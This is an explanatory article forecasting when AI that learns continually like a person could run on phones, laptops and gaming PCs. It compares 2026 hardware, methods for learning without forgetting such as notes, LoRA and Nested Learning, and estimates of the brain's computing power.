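# When AI that learns like a person could run on personal devices, and what hardware it would need

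## What is being forecast, and on which machines

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people use runs in data centres. A phone or laptop sends a request over the internet, specialised processors in the data centre work out the answer, and the device displays it. On-device AI runs on the phone or laptop itself, so it works without a connection and private data stays on the device. Small-scale versions are already common. It is still unclear how far this can go, and in particular whether a phone bought some years from now could run an assistant that learns a new job from its owner as a new colleague would, without relying on a data centre.

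Human-like learning means learning new tasks from few examples, continuing to learn in use, and keeping earlier skills. For example, a new colleague who has seen an expense claim filled in once or twice gets the third one mostly right, remembers her boss's corrections the next month, and still knows how to use the office calendar. Current phones still rely on data centres for much less than this. Siri AI, the assistant Apple (2026) presented with the iPhone 18 Pro in September, can draw on the owner's messages, emails and photos. But Apple splits the work between the phone and its own servers, and it sets daily limits on features that rely on server-side models, including Siri AI.

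### How a model works, and what it asks of a machine

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of arithmetic. Text, sound or an image goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by stored numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums (a common one replaces every negative value with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The stored numbers, called weights or parameters, hold everything the network has learned. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the last layer produces a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

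Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Inference is using the trained network to answer a question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on new data, usually far less than the original training used.

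A model can also adapt without any change to its weights, through in-context learning. The owner or the software around the model can put instructions, worked examples or old emails into the input, and the model uses them for as long as they stay there. Siri AI's use of personal messages looks like this kind of adaptation, though Apple does not specify the mechanism.

Running a model requires its weights, and the companies behind frontier models (the most capable at a given date) mostly keep the weights on their own servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

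Two numbers describe a machine's speed, FLOP/s and memory bandwidth. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many of these a processor does each second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from its memory. Bandwidth usually matters more for language models on small machines, because the processor has to read all the weights to produce each token. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, which summarizes an article by the engineers Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi, calls bandwidth the real bottleneck on phones and says people pay too much attention to arithmetic speed. Apple (2026) introduced its M5 Max laptop chip in March and attributed the chip's faster token generation to its higher bandwidth.

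Quantization eases the problem by storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers typically train a model at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the model to 4 GB, and the processor then has a quarter as much to read for every token. The rounding loses some accuracy, but good methods preserve most of the model's quality, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance.

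### Running a model, changing it, and training one from scratch

The question of when this kind of AI will reach personal devices could refer to any of three events. A personal device here is a phone, laptop or gaming PC that one person owns and powers from a battery or a wall socket. The device could run a capable model, update the model's weights so that the network keeps what the owner teaches it, or train a capable model from scratch, starting from random weights. Knowing when devices can do the first is little help in predicting when they will do the other two.

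A gaming PC can already run a capable AI model, at least on a loose definition of "capable". Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated from data up to August 2025 that open models small enough for one top gaming card match the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, OpenAI's o1, a frontier model of December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74%. Its 32 billion weights fill about 16 GB at 4 bits each, half the memory of the top card.

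That result needs two qualifications. Epoch AI itself cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The standard for "capable" also keeps rising. On a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, also in Epoch's data, EXAONE scored 51 and o1 scored 52, but Grok 4, which xAI had released six days before EXAONE, scored 68.

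Even a perfect match would not show whether the model will learn anything from its owner. LG finished training the model before it released the weights, and a year of daily inference on the owner's PC would not change them.

Changing the weights means doing training on the device, which takes more memory than inference. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance offers a useful snapshot of how far apart the two were in 2026. It reports that models with fewer than a billion weights now handle many practical tasks on phones, and that the software for running them has matured to the point where nobody needs a custom build. Fine-tuning on the phone appears only in its closing list of what comes next, as something that "could" one day fit a model to its user without sending private data away. So at a single date, in a single survey of the field, running a model was routine engineering and changing one was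 a hope. (A device that can change its weights has not thereby learned well, either. New training can damage old skills.)

Training from scratch is much further off than the marketing suggests. Apple (2026) advertised its March MacBook Pro laptops as fit for "intensive AI model training", but it didn't specify a model or size, and the phrase would cover fine-tuning a tiny model for a few hours.

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the best gaming card on the market, can start running a model with 8 billion weights moments after the download ends, but training the same model on it would take years. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens of text, a realistic amount for a recent open model, takes around 7 × 10²³ operations. The card does about 105 trillion operations a second in ordinary arithmetic, according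 to the chip database TechPowerUp, and at that rate training would take about 220 years. The card also has special circuits for AI, with a peak of 3,352 trillion operations a second according to the specifications in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. No real training run comes near that peak, but even one that held it throughout would take almost seven years.

The assistant in the opening question does not need to meet all of these requirements. Just as a new colleague arrives already educated, an assistant could start from weights trained in a data centre and do only its later learning on the phone. It needs a capable model that runs there and some way of keeping what its owner teaches it. One of the main disagreements in the field is whether this requires changing the weights or whether a good enough store of notes fed into the input would do.

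### The machines on sale in late 2026

The table below covers the phone, the gaming PC, and three laptops with shared memory, because laptops vary so much. Apple gives no absolute figures for the phone's memory size or bandwidth, so the memory size comes from a third-party listing, 91mobiles' *Apple iPhone 18 Pro 2TB Specifications*. The phone's free memory and bandwidth are the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's figures for phones in general. The MacBook figures come from Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*. RTX Spark is a new NVIDIA chip for Windows laptops. NVIDIA lists its memory and power, and the bandwidth comes from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote*.

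| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak arithmetic speed | Sustained power | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB; on phones often under 4 GB is free | Phones in general: 50–90 GB/s | No absolute figure from Apple | No figure from Apple; battery holds about 16 watt-hours | From $1,199 |
| Laptop: MacBook Pro, M6 | 16–32 GB, shared | 153–170 GB/s | No figure from Apple | No figure from Apple; 70 W adapter | From $1,999 |
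| Laptop: MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 36–128 GB, shared | 460–614 GB/s | No figure from Apple | No figure from Apple; 96 W or 140 W adapter | From $4,099 |
| Laptop: RTX Spark N1X | Up to 128 GB, shared | 300 GB/s | 1,000 trillion operations/s (4-bit numbers, best case) | 45–80 W for the chip | Depends on the laptop maker |
| Gaming PC: RTX 5090 card | 32 GB on the card | 1,790 GB/s | 105 trillion FLOP/s; 3,352 trillion operations/s on AI circuits | 575 W for the card; 1,000 W supply for the PC | Card alone from $6,599 |

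In these laptops, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, an arrangement that Apple brought to its computers in 2020 and that NVIDIA has now followed, as The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark* explains. In a gaming PC, the graphics card has its own memory, and a model has to fit inside it to run at full speed. The largest laptop configuration can therefore hold a model up to four times the size of anything that fits on the gaming card, less whatever the operating system takes. But it reads that model much more slowly, because the card has about three times the bandwidth of the fastest MacBook and six times that of RTX Spark. The phone has less memory and less bandwidth than the other machines. With under 4 GB free, it has room for fewer than 8 billion weights even at 4 bits each. Apple says the new phone's chip has 50% more bandwidth than last year's, so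 if last year's chip was within the general range, the new one has between 75 and 135 GB/s.

One maker's 4-bit peak speed can't be compared directly with another maker's 16-bit figure. Both figures for the RTX 5090 describe the same chip, yet they differ by a factor of 32. Shorter numbers are quicker to multiply, and special circuits multiply them quicker still. NVIDIA's claim of up to 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) for RTX Spark also assumes "sparsity", meaning that the chip skips some multiplications because the weights involved are zero. The Decoder describes that figure as a theoretical best case.

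Sustained power is the figure manufacturers are most reluctant to disclose, and for a phone it may be the most important one. A chip can run faster for a few seconds than for an hour, because heat builds up. Apple moved the iPhone's memory out of the path through which the processor sheds heat and put it alongside, so that the processor could sit directly against a larger cooling chamber. It claims this improves sustained performance by up to 40%. The battery is also a limit. At the normal voltage of a phone cell, the capacity that 91mobiles lists is roughly 16 watt-hours, which the gaming card at full load would use up in less than two minutes.

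Prices for this hardware rose in 2026. The RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999, but in November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found none at Newegg below $6,599, so Epoch AI's description of it as a card for under $2,500 no longer holds. The cause is demand from AI. Memory manufacturers have shifted production to the chips that data centres want, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, which leaves less memory for gaming cards. Laptop prices also rose, but less sharply. Hindustan Times' *Apple hikes prices by up to 42%* reports that the cheapest MacBook Pro with an M5 Max went from $3,599 to $4,099 in June, which Apple attributed to the cost of memory and storage. A version with a better screen starts at $4,499, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple reveals OLED touchscreen MacBook Pro with Dynamic Island*, and the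 M6 model starts at $1,999 with 16 GB of memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple MacBook Pro M6 just unveiled with 30% faster graphics*. Memory is what a personal device most needs to run a larger model, so demand from data centres is currently raising the price of devices that might one day work without them.

Some people argue that human intelligence depends on quantum effects in the brain, which might put it out of reach of every machine in the table. Others hope that quantum computers will supply the computing power that ordinary chips lack. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a quantum computer might speed up learning even if the brain doesn't depend on quantum effects.

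## What it means for a machine to learn as people do

A new colleague needs few examples, learns on the job and keeps her old skills. She can also work things out without an example, such as how the company's new software handles receipts. A machine that learns as people do would need all four abilities. Existing systems have some without the others, so each ability needs its own test.

Counting the examples a system learns from is easier than testing whether it learns in use or keeps earlier skills. To test for learning in use, researchers give a system a series of related tasks, give the same tasks to a copy that is reset before each one, and compare the scores. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this with five series of 100 tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) builds one of its series from 22 bug reports about a single piece of software, so what a system learns about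 the code while fixing one bug might help it fix the next. To test whether a system keeps earlier skills, researchers give it the old tasks again.

It is harder to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar task, because the researchers must not prepare the training for it. In *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, described what this kind of learning requires. A system that learned at a human level would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and figure out what problem it was trying to solve. It would then have to absorb what it learned without overwriting old memories.

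### How many words a child needs

People and machines differ most in the number of examples they learn from, at least when the machine is a network that starts from random weights. The 15 trillion tokens in the training calculation above are about 11 trillion words. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear 100 million words in almost 14 years, but would need about 1.5 million years to hear 11 trillion. The model therefore trains on over 100,000 times as much language as a teenager has heard.

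Researchers use the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, to find out how far better methods can close this gap. The organisers limit entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Entrants may train on the text up to ten times, and the rules don't limit computing, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The contest therefore rewards learning well from little text, regardless of how much hardware that takes.

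In 2025, AMLM was the best entry on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. It learns by filling in blanked-out words, and it changes which words it blanks out as training goes on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues won the first Chinese edition in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official English tests for 2026, which cover grammar, everyday knowledge and keeping track of objects through a passage. The tests also compare models with people, for example by checking whether a model learns words in roughly the order that children do.

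A model can do well on exercises like these and still be useless as an assistant. The comparison with children is also loose. Only 39% of the text in the first edition's collections was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). Children also learn by looking at and handling things.

The gap in learning efficiency between people and machines matters less for an assistant that has already been trained. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, a trained model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a handful of examples in its input, often about as efficiently as a person. But this learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it lasts only as long as the conversation.

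### Why new learning damages old skills

The obvious fix, continuing to train the model on whatever its owner teaches it, can cause catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines this as a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks when a model trains on new data.

A network with only two weights can show how learning something new disrupts what was learned before. It takes two numbers, multiplies the first by weight *a* and the second by weight *b*, and adds the results. Suppose it has been trained to give 2 for the input (1, 1), which set both weights to 1. It must now learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0), where it currently gives 1. Changing *b* would make no difference, because *b* is multiplied by zero, so training leaves *b* alone and raises *a* to 3. The network now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

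The network could have learned both lessons, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would get both right. Training didn't find those values because the old example was no longer in the data, so nothing corrected the network's errors on it. In a language model, each weight affects an enormous number of answers, so a week of training on expense claims can change weights that the model's French or arithmetic depends on. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this kind of forgetting in tiny networks over 35 years ago. There is some evidence that larger language models forget more.

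One remedy, called replay, mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the two-weight network trains on both examples together, it does settle at *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. But a phone's owner doesn't have the trillions of words the developer trained the model on, and retraining on even a sample of them makes every training session longer.

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data. It adds a penalty for moving a weight away from its old value, and the penalty is heavier for weights that matter more to the old answers. In the example both weights matter equally. If the penalty counts for as much as the error on the new lesson, training stops at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The network then gives 2 on the new lesson, where the correct answer is 3, and 3 on the old one, where the correct answer is 2. Both the improvement on the new lesson and the error on the old one are half what they would be without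 the penalty. A heavier penalty would keep the old answer closer to correct but leave the new one further off.

The same trade-off appears in real networks. *Continual Learning requires Rethinking Learning Architectures* criticises both replay and elastic weight consolidation for preserving old solutions and learning new material too slowly. Other methods reset parts of a network to make room for new learning, but risk erasing what the network had already learned.

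Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe showed in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* that a method that avoided forgetting optimally would need a perfect memory of the past. It would also generally have to solve an NP-hard problem, a type for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. But the result applies to optimal methods, and people don't learn optimally. Someone who passed calculus 12 years ago may have forgotten most of it, but she forgot it gradually rather than all at once when she learned to drive.

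Neuroscientists usually explain human learning by a division of labour between two parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a small structure deep inside the brain, quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex, the outer layer, changes slowly. Standard language models have no counterpart to the hippocampus.

### Four substitutes

Developers have four main ways around the problem. The simplest is in-context learning. Notes and retrieval extend it beyond one conversation. The system writes down what it may need, searches its notes when a related task comes up, and adds the relevant ones to the input. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude work this way. In periodic fine-tuning, someone collects batches of experience and trains the model on each one. In central retraining, the developer retrains the model in a data centre and every device downloads the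 new version.

| Substitute | Few examples | Learning in use | Keeping earlier skills | Working out an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Yes | Yes, until the input is cleared | Weights are safe, but new material in the input can crowd out old | Where familiar concepts are enough; disputed beyond that |
| Notes and retrieval | Yes, if the right note reaches the input | Yes, for anything the model can put into words | Weights are safe, but notes can be wrong, out of date or hard to find | The same as in-context learning |
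| Periodic fine-tuning | Poor | In batches | At risk | No; somebody has to choose the training data |
| Central retraining | No | No; new versions come months apart | Good, if developers mix in old data | No; developers decide what to teach |

Fine-tuning does badly on few examples because one person produces so little text. Even a month's record of someone's work is a tiny amount to train on, according to *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), an essay that argues for notes instead. A popular technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the damage by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which takes up no more memory than a short phone video. It suits small adjustments better than large new skills, in Transformer's account. (Whether a phone could do the training at all is a separate question.)

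Central retraining improves the model's general abilities, which notes can't do. But the new version contains nothing about the owner unless the developer has received the owner's data, and keeping that data private is one reason to run the model on the device.

That leaves notes as the main candidate for a personal assistant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long a model could keep adding notes before running out of space. Suppose the model accepts one million tokens of input, and the system reserves 500,000 of them for the current task. The other 500,000 can hold short notes that stay in the input all the time. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the notes fill that space in 50 days. By then, in the essay's scenario, the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. Detailed documentation takes no permanent space in the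 input because it stays on disk, where the model can look it up.

These figures are hypothetical, and the essay treats them as close to a worst case. If the notes grew by only 1,000 tokens a day, they would fit for 500 days. But the example assumes a machine that can handle a million tokens. A standard language model stores a record of every token in its input while it works, so its memory use grows with the notes. A phone has far less memory to spare than a data centre.

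In 2026 the bigger difficulty was getting systems to use their notes well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on series of tasks in fields such as software engineering, database querying and demand forecasting, and separated what the models learned along the way from what they could already do. The models often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Dedicated memory systems didn't fix this, and leaving the earlier material in the input worked better.

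*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that current models aren't yet good at judging what a fresh copy of themselves would need to know, which could explain results like this. The author proposes training them to do so by scoring a model on how well later copies perform with its notes. This is plausible because developers could automate the scoring, but the author had not tried it.

### Could a model learn to learn by imitation?

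Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, thinks notes fail for a deeper reason. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues against the idea that a model trained to imitate people could also pick up their way of learning. His standard for continual learning is a system like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which did more than keep track of facts. It started from random weights and reached expert level by playing against itself, with no experts to copy, while a fixed rule changed its weights as it played.

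His argument starts with a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights over millions of steps. Researchers record its play as it improves from clumsy to expert, and train a transformer (the standard design for language models) to predict each next move. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. To keep improving as the original program would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes from its input.

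Byrnes says an ideal imitator could do this because it would search through every possible program and find the learning algorithm itself. Training a transformer searches only what a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers, and settles on whatever comes closest to the recorded moves. Byrnes sees no reason to expect a trained transformer to contain a complete second learning algorithm, with its own network and its own rule for changing weights. Developers also can't find the right learning algorithm by trying huge numbers of them, because running even one at scale is expensive. He concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of steps of learning is to carry them out and actually change the weights, which is no longer learning by imitation.

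Byrnes applies similar reasoning to notes and long inputs. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on it into the model's input. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly, though nobody has run the experiment. The concepts build on each other, and for each token it writes, the model has only a fixed number of layers to work up from the first concept to the last. A student reading the same books would gradually change until she understood sentences that had meant nothing to her before.

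A commenter on the essay gives the best reply, which is that a model can write down its intermediate conclusions. The limit on layers applies to one pass, but the next pass can start from what the model has written. If it writes a good explanation of a matrix, its early layers can draw on that explanation from then on, much as if the weights had changed. Developers could also use trial and error to train models to write the explanations that most help the models themselves. The commenter accepts that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient. Byrnes answers that textbooks are already full of good explanations, and that another one doesn't help a model that can't follow any of them.

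Small experiments have not settled the matter. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can mimic a small number of weight updates, but his claim is about millions of them. He also says none of the published studies he has read show the imitator discovering a better strategy than its teacher's.

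How much this matters for a personal assistant depends on what its owner wants to teach it. Expense rules, names and preferences are new facts built from concepts the model already has, so the assistant could keep them in notes even if Byrnes is right. His argument counts against the more ambitious hope that a device could develop as a person does over a 20-year career. Even *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which opposes his view, expects real gains in intelligence to come only with the next generation of models.

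Byrnes expects somebody to eventually invent a method that learns continually by changing its weights. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a major new method could arrive soon. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting *T* more. The usual formula puts the chance of lasting at least *t* more years at *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is 75% when *t* is a third of *T*. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

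This is a reasonable argument against assuming a long delay. It is weaker as a forecast of continual learning, because the next advance as important as the transformer might solve a different problem.

### Weights that change at different speeds

One candidate for a new method comes from Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which points out that a transformer works at only two speeds. Its attention layers, which relate the tokens in the input to each other, respond to every new token but keep nothing once the input is gone. Its feedforward layers, which store long-term knowledge, don't change after training. The researchers compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

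A design called Hope adds intermediate learning speeds. It replaces the frozen feedforward layers with a chain of blocks, each of which updates its weights after a set number of tokens. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon lose information, while those that update less often retain it for longer. The network can partly recover information lost by a fast block from the slower ones. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a memory that changes its own weights as it processes input and generates part of its own training signal.

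To test continual learning, the team converted Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to Hope and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn to sort text into categories that arrived in stages. The three tests covered 150 types of customer request, 77 types of banking query and 70 encyclopedia topics. Hope was more accurate than in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation in all three.

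The team also had models learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the input. When the models learned one language after the other, in-context learning scores fell to roughly what the model scored without the material. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores in-context learning had reached on each language separately.

The researchers also trained smaller versions from scratch. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 53.4% for a similar transformer. Hope did much worse than the transformer at exact recall. In one test, which required finding the right line among many similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept the attention layers scored 60.8%. An assistant that has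 to find one particular receipt would probably need the version with attention layers.

These results on keeping earlier skills are encouraging but narrow. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that methods in this field often fail outside standard classification tests, and three of Hope's successes were on such tests. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general. Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He also noted that people still have to prepare the training data, so the results don't show that Hope can work out an unfamiliar task by itself.

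Much of the 2026 work on changing weights kept the standard transformer and changed how it was trained. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. In one version, the model has worked examples in its input when it acts as the teacher but not when it acts as the student. Training adjusts the student's weights until it gives the teacher's answers without the examples. This moves what the model picked up from its input into its weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applied the approach to the forgetting problem in January, and *iSDFT* (2026) followed with a variant in September. Byrnes doubts that any such loop could get genuinely new concepts into a model, though an owner who only wants the model to retain her corrections doesn't need it to learn new concepts.

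In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a LoRA add-on for the main model, without a separate fine-tuning run. This could suit a phone, because running a network takes less memory than training one.

A data centre saves money by running many people's requests through the same weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that a separate set of weights for each user would undo much of that saving. A phone or gaming PC avoids this loss because it already holds its own copy of the model and serves one person. However, it would still have to compute the weight changes itself, in addition to running the model.

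## How much computing the brain does, and whether a gaming PC could match it

The amount of computing the human brain does must be enough for human-like learning, because the brain already learns that way. If a gaming PC can do as much, slow chips are not what stops it from learning like a person. This argument assumes that ordinary computation can reproduce what the brain does, and supporters of quantum theories of the brain dispute that.

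The amount of computing the brain does is an upper bound on what AI that learns like a person would need, and the true requirement could be much lower. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the problem to building a brick bridge across a river that already has one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a new one, but fewer might be enough too.

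### Scaling up from the retina

One way to estimate how much computing the brain does is to work out how much a machine needs to imitate a part that machines can already imitate, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job is fairly well understood. About 100 million receptor cells take in light, other layers of cells process the signals, and roughly a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain.

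Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do what the retina does, or about 1,000 for each fibre in the optic nerve. He multiplied this by 100,000 to cover the whole brain, giving 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) calculations a second. The RTX 5090 can do 105 trillion a second in ordinary arithmetic, so by this estimate one gaming card already matches the brain's computing speed.

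Carlsmith gives such estimates limited weight, partly because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina. It is also unclear how much computing a full imitation of the retina would take. Some very simple models do well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister described one whose predictions of retinal cells' responses to film had an 80% correlation with the real responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings of the same film had only an 85–90% correlation with each other, so no model could do much better.

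But other researchers have imitated single neurons, including retinal ones, with deep networks that need between 10 million and 10 billion operations a second per cell. Even at 10 million, simulating the million cells whose fibres leave the retina would take 10,000 times as many operations a second as Moravec estimated for the whole retina. Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence, since a model can be larger than its task requires.

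### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith relies more on a second method, which counts the brain's signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. When enough input builds up, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to the synapses it has with other neurons. Each synapse has a strength that determines how much a spike affects the receiving cell, much like a weight in an artificial network. The calculation is:

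operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Carlsmith uses an average spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second for each neuron. The brain could not supply the energy for the average rates of more than 100 per second that several older estimates assumed, though neurons can fire that fast. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

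The number of operations per spike depends on how much of the biology matters. In the simplest account, a spike changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount set by the synapse's strength, which takes one addition. The real effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations for this. Carlsmith uses 100 as his upper figure to leave room for other complications.

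With 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second. The high end is 10¹⁴ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁷ if there are 10¹⁵ synapses. This range is equivalent to between a tenth of one RTX 5090 gaming card and about 1,000 cards.

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, only about 100 billion, but the simulation may have to update each neuron every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. A simple standard model of a neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations a second, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about a million operations a second per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Both totals are within Carlsmith's range, though the second is at the very top.

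Dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input, could push the total higher because they may process signals before passing them on. If a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up and then applies one rule that takes 10 operations, the total is 1,010 operations. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own rule before the cell combines the results, the total is 1,120. Since a tree of branches can't apply more rules than it has inputs, this kind of processing could multiply the number of operations by 11 at most. However, that limit assumes the model handles every input at every time step. If it handles only the spikes that arrive, as the low totals assume, then updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the number of operations by 100 or even 1,000.

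One experiment suggests a much larger number. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 20 billion operations a second. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about 20 million gaming cards. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a far smaller network was enough.

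Carlsmith doesn't take this as strong evidence, because it comes from one unpublished study, and the researchers expected that someone could find a smaller network that worked. The amount of computing needed to predict something is also a poor guide to how much that thing can compute. A hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, even though forecasters need a supercomputer to predict one.

He also considered two other methods. The table translates all four into gaming cards, at 10¹⁴ operations a second each.

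| Method | Starting point | Operations per second | RTX 5090 cards, counting arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| Functional | A part of the brain that machines can imitate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ in older estimates; higher with recent deep networks | 0.01 to 10, or more |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit | At most about 10²² | At most about 100 million |
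| Communication | How fast the brain moves signals around, compared with computers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 100 to 3,000 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, which is about what ten gaming graphics cards can do. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He made these judgments after consulting more than 30 experts, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also assumed that the computer would have as much memory and bandwidth as it could use, which personal devices don't have.

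### The case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes doubts that language models can learn as people do, but he argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one gaming card would probably be enough to run human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). His standard for "human-level" is a system that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He also thinks a real AGI must keep changing its weights as it works, so his claim covers both inference and learning during use, but not the original training.

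Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and takes the lower figure at almost every step. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because, as far as he can tell, the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treated every neuron as a richly connected cortical pyramidal cell. His estimate is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

He then allows one operation per spike. He compares a neuron to a transistor. A full physical model of a transistor has dozens of adjustable settings, but someone simulating a computer chip can treat it as an on-off switch. A neuron may likewise be physically complicated but play a simple part in the brain's calculations. He cites one theory in which dendrites do little more than check whether certain inputs arrive together.

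Byrnes then divides the estimate by about 100, because he thinks programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the same method directly for a computer chip, without simulating neurons. He compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which is at least thousands of times slower than having the laptop multiply them directly. He lowers the estimate slightly further because the brain spends some of its effort on things like smell, and because it did not evolve to do science.

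These steps bring the estimate down to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations a second. Byrnes settles on a figure 100 to 1,000 times higher, 10¹⁴, as "a very conservative upper bound". The RTX 4090, the top gaming card when he was writing, does 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is close enough to 10¹⁴ for an estimate this rough.

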